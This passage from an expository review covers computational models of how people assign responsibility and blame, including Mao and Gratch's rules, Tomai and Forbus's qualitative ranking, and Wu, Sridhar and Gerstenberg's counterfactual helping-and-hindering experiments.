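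The model treats similar cases differently. In the third story, the chairman hears about the harm, rejects a harmless alternative and says that he only wants the profit. The lieutenant does much the same, though he never states his goal. The chairman's degree is low and the lieutenant's is high, because the observer applies the rule about side effects to the chairman and the comparison of options to the lieutenant.

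People also divided the blame between the two, whereas the model assigned responsibility to only one person in each story. The vice-president who obeyed after objecting still received a blame rating of 3.23, and the chairman who left the choice to her received 4.13. An order or a free choice shifted only part of the blame from one to the other.

Mao and Gratch used their rules to guide how they wrote the stories, adding or changing a line to supply the evidence a rule needed. This is a sensible way to check each rule, but it makes people's answers more likely to agree with the rules. In a real argument at work, people interrupt one another, hint at objections and leave things out. The experiment doesn't show how well the rules would work in such an argument, or whether people outside one university would give the same answers.

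### Who shot the prisoner?

In another experiment, first reported in 2005, Mao and Gratch compared their model with three others. Twenty-seven staff and graduate students from the same university read four versions of the story about ten marksmen and chose who was responsible and who was to blame.

One of the rival models always blames whoever directly caused the death, and another always blames the highest authority. The third uses Chockler and Halpern's definitions. The table shows whom each model blames:

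| Story | Most common answers | Direct cause | Highest authority | Chockler and Halpern | Mao and Gratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commander, and one unknown rifle has live bullets | All marksmen | Marksman with live bullets | No answer | All marksmen | All marksmen |
| A commander orders them to fire | Commander | Marksman with live bullets | Commander | Commander and all marksmen | Commander |
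| They refuse, and he repeats the order | Commander | Marksman with live bullets | Commander | Commander and all marksmen | Commander |
| He orders them to fire, but each chooses live bullets or blanks | Marksmen with live bullets, with or without the commander | Marksmen with live bullets | Commander | Depends on the set-up | Marksmen with live bullets |

In the version without a commander, 19 people blamed all the marksmen, three blamed only the one with live bullets and five blamed nobody. In Mao and Gratch's model, the marksmen with blanks are to blame because they took part in a plan to kill the prisoner, so each made a failed attempt. They are also to blame under Chockler and Halpern's definitions, because each man thought his rifle might be the one with live bullets.

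When the marksmen choose their own ammunition, the commander coerces them into firing but not into killing. The prisoner goes free if they all choose blanks, so a man who loads live bullets creates the condition for the death himself. Under Mao and Gratch's model, only the men who loaded live bullets are therefore to blame. Some participants agreed, but about as many also blamed the commander.

Mao and Gratch's model did best overall, matching the most common answer in three stories and partly matching it in the fourth, but the comparison is unfair to Chockler and Halpern. When the commander gives the order, their definitions give him a degree of blame of 1 and each marksman 1/10. Mao and Gratch counted this as blaming the commander and all the marksmen, which didn't match the most common answer. If participants had rated how much each person was to blame, the same numbers might have matched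 quite well. Mao and Gratch also describe Chockler and Halpern's model as normative, meaning it concerns how people should assign blame, so a mismatch with popular opinion needn't be a fault.

The stories with a commander are good evidence that a model of blame should include coercion. They are weaker evidence for the detailed rules for inferring it, since always blaming the highest authority works equally well in two of the three stories.

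### Ranking blame instead of grading it

Tomai and Forbus address the model's problems by replacing its yes-or-no judgments with amounts. A person can have more or less intention, foreknowledge and responsibility, and can be under more or less coercion. Because nobody knows how to measure these amounts, Tomai and Forbus use qualitative reasoning, which infers which of two quantities is larger from what influences them, without giving either a number. For example, if two people are alike except that one was under more coercion, the one under more coercion is less responsible.

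They apply this to the eight characters in the four chairman stories, two per story, and sort them into three groups:

- **Acted on false information.** The chairman is less responsible than the vice-president who told him the programme was harmless, because he had less control over the mistake.
- **Acted under coercion.** The vice-president who objected is less responsible than the one who simply obeyed, because her unwillingness is clearer.
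- **Acted with some intention and without coercion.** The chairman who left the choice to the vice-president is less responsible than she is, and less than the two chairmen who ordered the harmful programme.

Everyone in the last group is more responsible than anyone in the other two. Tomai and Forbus don't rank the first two groups against each other, because ignorance and coercion both reduce control and it isn't clear which reduces it more. Shaver's theory would rank those who didn't know below those who knew but were coerced. That ranking would have been wrong here, because people gave 3.73 to the vice-president who didn't know about the harm and only 3.23 to the one who knew and objected.

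The eight characters form 28 pairs. The revised model ranks one character above the other in 21 of them, and in all 21 the higher-ranked character also received the higher average blame rating. This clearly improves on a model that assigns a low degree of responsibility to the most heavily blamed characters and none to the rest.

But 16 of those 21 rankings come from the division between the last group and the other two. Three more depend on rules about a superior who leaves a harmful choice to a subordinate, and only one character does that. Tomai and Forbus also built their model after Mao and Gratch had collected the ratings, and tested it on those same ratings. New stories would test the model much better.

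The revised model also needs a broad definition of intention. Tomai and Forbus assume that someone who is certain of an effect and authorises the action intends the effect at least a little, which is close to oblique intent. This puts the chairmen who ordered the harmful programme in the last group and lets the model predict how heavily people blamed them. But when the chairman gave the order after a simple warning, 20 of the 30 readers said the harm wasn't his intention. It would be simpler to let knowledge increase blame directly, as Malle and colleagues' path model allows.

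Tomai and Forbus make a prediction that could test their view. People blamed the vice-president who chose the simple way less than the chairmen who ordered the harmful programme, so they should also think she had less intention to harm the environment. Mao and Gratch's model implies the opposite, since it treats the harm as intended by her but not by the chairmen. Nobody asked the participants whether she intended the harm.

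Neither model includes justifications. Tomai and Forbus therefore speak of responsibility rather than blame in *Plenty of Blame to Go Around*, an earlier account of their approach. Suppose the lieutenant had learned by radio that the other unit would be overrun without two more squads. He would still be responsible for splitting his troop, but many people would no longer blame him for it. An observer using either model would have to account for that justification separately.

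Tomai and Forbus's approach gives a more sensible account of the training exercise. The lieutenant is more responsible than the sergeant because he knew what would happen and nobody coerced him, whether or not he wanted the troop to split. The sergeant keeps some responsibility, though less than if he had obeyed without objecting. If Lopez didn't know that moving the squads would split the troop, the approach's rules can't determine whether he is more or less responsible than the sergeant, who knew and told him to go anyway.

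## Helping and hindering: responsibility from intention and counterfactuals

The program playing the sergeant got most of its information about the lieutenant from conversation. An observer who can only watch has to work out from movements whether one agent is helping another or getting in its way. This is harder than inferring a destination, because helping can take many forms, such as clearing a walker's path, pushing her along or stepping aside.

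### Valuing another agent's reward

Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder* (2009), define helping by what the helper values. Its reward includes the reward it expects the other agent to get:

$$\text{helper's reward} = \rho \times \mathbb{E}[\text{other agent's reward}] - \text{cost of helper's action}$$

The number ρ (rho) measures how much the agent cares about the other agent relative to its own effort. It is positive for a helper and negative for a hinderer, who gains when the other agent loses.

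Suppose a small agent is one step from a flower that it values at 1, and its next step will succeed with probability 0.6. A large agent could push it there for certain, at a cost of 1. Counting only this step, the push raises the small agent's expected reward by 0.4. If ρ is 5, pushing is worth 5 × 0.4 − 1 = 1 to the large agent. If ρ is 2, pushing is worth −0.2, so a helper with this lower ρ stays where it is. A hinderer with a ρ of −5 would lose 3 by pushing.

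The observer uses inverse planning, as it does for a single walker, but considers both agents' goals together. It can therefore conclude that one is helping the other without knowing beforehand what the other wants.

Ullman and colleagues tested this on 20 adults with animations of two agents in a maze. "Small" wanted either a flower or a tree, and about 40% of its moves failed. "Large" could push Small and, in half the scenarios, a boulder. Large might also want the flower or the tree, or it might want to help or hinder Small. Participants saw 24 scenarios, each stopped at four different points, and chose a goal for each agent.

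In one scenario, Large passes over both the flower and the tree, so it could want either. It then steps off and blocks Small. That step was strong evidence of hindering for both the participants and the model.

The researchers compared their model with one that used ten movement cues, such as the distance between the agents. These are the correlations with people's judgments of Large's goal:

| Large's goal | Inverse planning | Movement cues |
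|---|---:|---:|
| Flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Helping | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Hindering | 0.81 | 0.66 |

The cue model worked well for simple goals, but it often couldn't distinguish helping from hindering, even though the researchers had fitted it to people's answers. It also transferred badly from scenarios without a boulder to scenarios with one, where its correlation was only 0.42.

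In one scenario, Large pushes Small one step towards the flower and then goes off to the tree. People took the push as strong evidence of helping, but under the planning model it was not, because Small was so close to the flower that a helper, like the one with a ρ of 2, could have saved itself the effort. Ullman and colleagues also point out that people often help with goals they think are very unlikely to succeed, which their model doesn't explain.

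### Replaying the scene without the helper

An agent can intend to help and still make things worse. To judge whether it helped, an observer needs to know what would have happened without it. *A computational model of responsibility judgments from counterfactual simulations and intention inferences* (Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, 2023) uses one planner to infer what the agent intended and to simulate this counterfactual.

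In their animations, an agent called Red has ten time steps to reach a star. Another agent, Blue, can push and pull boxes, and wants to help or hinder Red. In one scenario, Blue pushes a box to the left, and Red has to turn back and runs out of time. The model judges Blue as follows:

1. **Intention.** The planner works out what a helpful Blue and a hindering Blue would each do. Suppose a hinderer would make this push with probability 0.6 and a helper with probability 0.05. If both were equally likely beforehand, the probability that Blue meant to hinder is now 0.92.
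2. **Counterfactual.** The model removes Blue and has the planner move Red again. It does this 1,000 times, with a 10% chance that Red stalls at each time step. If the route takes eight steps, Red can afford two stalls and will succeed in about 93% of the runs.
3. **Responsibility.** The model adds the two results together, using weights fitted to people's ratings.

The random stalls make the counterfactual a matter of degree. Red would succeed without Blue about 74% of the time if its route took nine steps, but only 35% of the time if it took all ten. Blue's push would then have made much less difference.

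Some evidence suggests that people run simulations of this kind. Gerstenberg (2024), in *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition*, describes an experiment that tracked people's eyes as they watched two balls collide. When people were asked whether one ball had caused the other to go through a gate, 27% of their rapid eye movements landed near the path the second ball would have taken on its own, compared with 8% when they were asked only where the ball ended up. Simulating Red is harder than simulating a ball, because the observer also has to imagine what Red would have decided to do.

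### Intention or counterfactual alone

In their first experiment, Wu and colleagues divided 200 people into four groups, who watched the same 24 animations. One group judged Blue's intention, another whether Red would have succeeded without Blue, a third Blue's effort and the fourth Blue's responsibility. The second experiment had another 200 participants and 24 animations. In half of these, Red anticipated what Blue would do.

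The researchers ran new versions of both experiments for a later paper. Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, in *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, used 30 scenarios and 200 people in the first, and 24 scenarios and 150 people in the second. The table shows how well different combinations of judgments predicted Blue's average responsibility rating:

| Predictors | 2023, first | 2023, second | Later, first | Later, second |
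|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Intention and counterfactual | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Intention only | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Counterfactual only | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Effort and counterfactual | 0.82 | – | 0.74 | – |
| Outcome and distances moved | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Intention and the counterfactual together predicted best every time, including in a test that allows for the extra predictor. Individual scenarios show why both matter. In one, Blue pushes a box in front of a star that another box is already blocking. Red would have failed anyway, and Blue hardly exerted itself, but people held Blue very responsible because it was clearly trying to hinder. In two others, Blue seems equally helpful, but one of them is missing a wall, so Red could have succeeded alone. People held Blue less responsible for Red's success in that scenario.

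Effort may matter more when partners share a goal. In *Actual or counterfactual?*, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) studied how people and ten large language models assign responsibility to partners in a shared task. People considered how much effort each partner made and how much they could have made. The models relied mainly on the force each partner exerted, and differed from people when judging failures rather than successes.

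The predictors behind the correlations of 0.92 to 0.95 were other participants' judgments of intention and the counterfactual, so those correlations don't test the planner. In the first 2023 experiment, the planner's own estimates correlated with those judgments at 0.97 for intention and 0.95 for the counterfactual. In the second, where Red sometimes anticipated Blue, the correlations fell to 0.72 and 0.80.

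The averages can also hide differences between people. In the later paper's second experiment, 50 people judged responsibility. The counterfactual alone best predicted the ratings of 21 of them, intention alone those of 15, and the combination those of 14. If some people considered only intention and others only the counterfactual, the average would fit a combination that nobody had used. That can't be the whole explanation, because the combination was best for at least half of the individuals in each of the other three experiments.

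### The helper who gets in the way

Wu and colleagues give the example of a young child who intends to help with the shopping but slows their parent down. Neither of the later paper's first two experiments included a Blue who tried to help but hindered Red. Whenever Blue tried to help and Red failed, Red would have failed without Blue too.

This gap matters because the two experiments produced different weights. Suppose *I* is how sure people are that Blue meant Red to fail, and *C* is how sure they are that Red would have succeeded without Blue, both from 0 to 100. The fitted formulas are

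$$\text{first experiment: } 2.68 + 0.69I + 0.25C$$

$$\text{second experiment: } 5.24 + 0.38I + 0.55C$$

For three kinds of Blue, they give these degrees of responsibility for Red's failure:

| Blue | *I* | *C* | First experiment's weights | Second experiment's weights |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tries to stop Red and does | 92 | 93 | 89 | 91 |
| Tries to stop Red, who would have failed anyway | 92 | 5 | 67 | 43 |
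| Tries to help but gets in the way | 8 | 93 | 31 | 59 |

The formulas agree about the successful hinderer but differ on whether the harmless hinderer or the harmful helper is more responsible. We would need scenarios with a harmful helper to find out which formula is closer to what people think. Adding the two judgments may be wrong for the harmful helper, since people might excuse an honest mistake almost completely.

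### Hindering without moving anything

Blue can also affect Red without changing the maze, just by signalling what it is going to do. In one of the 2023 animations, Blue goes to a box and picks it up. Red expects Blue to pull the box aside and heads that way, but Blue leaves the box where it was, so Red has to turn back and runs out of time.

This trick works only on a Red that thinks about Blue's intentions. Wu and colleagues therefore model agents with different levels of sophistication. A naive Red plans its route without considering what Blue wants, and a naive Blue assumes that Red is naive. A sophisticated Red infers what a naive Blue is trying to do, and a sophisticated Blue can exploit that inference. In the later paper, a sophisticated Blue has one goal for what happens to Red and another for how it appears to Red, so it can pretend to help.

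Participants who explained Red's failure in their own words often said that Blue had tricked it. In another animation where Blue didn't move any boxes, most of them blamed Red for doubting its route and turning round, and hardly mentioned Blue. People were unsure in both cases whether Red would have succeeded without Blue, but in the first case they were more confident that Blue was being deceptive and held it more responsible. Wu and colleagues suggest that Red's shorter detour in the second case may have made the deception less obvious, but they leave the question open.

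In a third of the scenarios in the later paper's second experiment, Blue pretended to help. Participants generally recognised what Blue really wanted, but Blue was trying to fool Red, not them, and they judged it after seeing how the trick ended. Recognising the intention is much harder for an observer who is the target of the trick or has to decide while it is still under way.

### Blaming the agent that was hindered

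In a third experiment in the later paper, 100 participants judged how responsible Red was for its own failure. Blue and Red met twice in the same maze, and Blue did the same thing both times. In half the scenarios, Blue hindered Red, and Red made the same mistake again. In the others, Blue helped, but Red took a different route the second time and failed. Half the participants saw both rounds, and half saw only the second.

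People who had seen the first round gave Red an average responsibility rating of 72.7 out of 100 for the second failure, compared with 44.0 from those who hadn't. Those who had seen it also held Blue less responsible, at 49.9 compared with 59.5. The model explains Red's rating with a different counterfactual, namely whether Red would have succeeded if it had learned from the first round. Its predictions for Red correlated with people's ratings at 0.79.

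People who saw Blue hinder Red twice disagreed more about whether Blue was a hinderer than people who saw it only once. This is puzzling, because a second identical act should have made people more certain.

Wu and colleagues link the higher ratings for Red to victim blaming, in which people focus on what the victim could have done differently. The model describes this tendency without justifying it. If a burglar climbs through the same unlocked window twice, the householder has been careless, but the burglar is hardly less to blame the second time.

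The choice of counterfactual therefore strongly affects who seems responsible. Wu and colleagues remove Blue from the scene but change only Red's beliefs. They acknowledge that people could make other comparisons, such as imagining a reasonable person in the same position, and that nobody yet knows how people choose among them.

### Lucky guesses and skilful saves

Gerstenberg, Ullman and colleagues (2018), in *Lucky or clever?*, argue that responsibility also depends on what observers learn from an action about what to expect of the person in future. Suppose a goalkeeper knows that a striker shoots to the right 80% of the time. If he dives left and saves the ball, he may have read the striker's movements. If a game-show contestant bets on a colour covering only 20% of a spinner and wins, she was probably lucky.

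In their first experiment, 83 people judged either goalkeepers or contestants. Goalkeepers got more credit for a save after an unlikely choice, while contestants got less credit for a win after one. Both got more blame for a failure after an unlikely choice.

The model combines the change in expected future success with how close the action came to making the difference, using Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility:

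$$\text{responsibility} = \alpha + w_1 \times \text{change in expectation} + w_2 \times \text{closeness to making the difference}$$

The researchers rate an unskilled goalkeeper's expected success at 0, an average one's at 0.63 and a skilled one's at 1. Before the shot, the probabilities of the three types are 0.26, 0.43 and 0.31, so expected success is 0.43 × 0.63 + 0.31 × 1 = 0.58. If the goalkeeper dives towards the 20% side and misses, people's probabilities for the three types become 0.61, 0.24 and 0.15, and his expected success falls to 0.30. The model predicts a blame rating of 70 out of 100, and people gave him 77. A goalkeeper who missed after diving towards the 80% side got a blame rating of only 32.

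Another experiment separated expectations from the action's effect. A gardener chooses a fertiliser with a 30% chance of working instead of one with a 70% chance, and the flower doesn't grow. His average blame rating was 74 if the other fertiliser would have worked and 36 if it would have failed too. When he chose the better fertiliser instead, the averages were 33 and 20. Across this experiment and a second one with goalkeepers and contestants, the full model's correlation with people's ratings was 0.86, compared with 0.70 for expectations alone and 0.63 for closeness alone.

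Averages were also misleading in the second experiment, where the researchers told people that some contestants could predict the spinner. The average credit for a correct guess hardly depended on how likely the guess was, but 27 people gave more credit for unlikely guesses and 14 gave less, depending on whether they thought such guesses showed skill.

These experiments concern ability, not moral character, but the same reasoning could help explain why people blame Blue for pointlessly blocking a star. Although the push made no difference to Red this time, it suggests that Blue will cause trouble again.

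### A Blue with its own plans

In Wu and colleagues' animations, Blue has no goal except to help or hinder Red. Participants could see the whole maze, knew that Red wanted the star, and rated Blue's intention on a scale from "definitely hinder" to "definitely help". Real people usually have goals of their own. Suppose a neighbour parks his van across your drive to unload a sofa, and you miss your train. You would have caught it if he hadn't parked there, but he wasn't trying to help or hinder you.

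The midpoint of the intention scale was labelled "unsure", so someone who knew that the neighbour was indifferent might give the same rating as someone who had no idea what he wanted. The formula also leaves out what the neighbour knew. If he had seen you come out with your suitcase and parked there anyway, most people would blame him more, even though his intention and the counterfactual would be the same. His case is like the chairman's, and an observer would have to add foreknowledge to the model to judge it.
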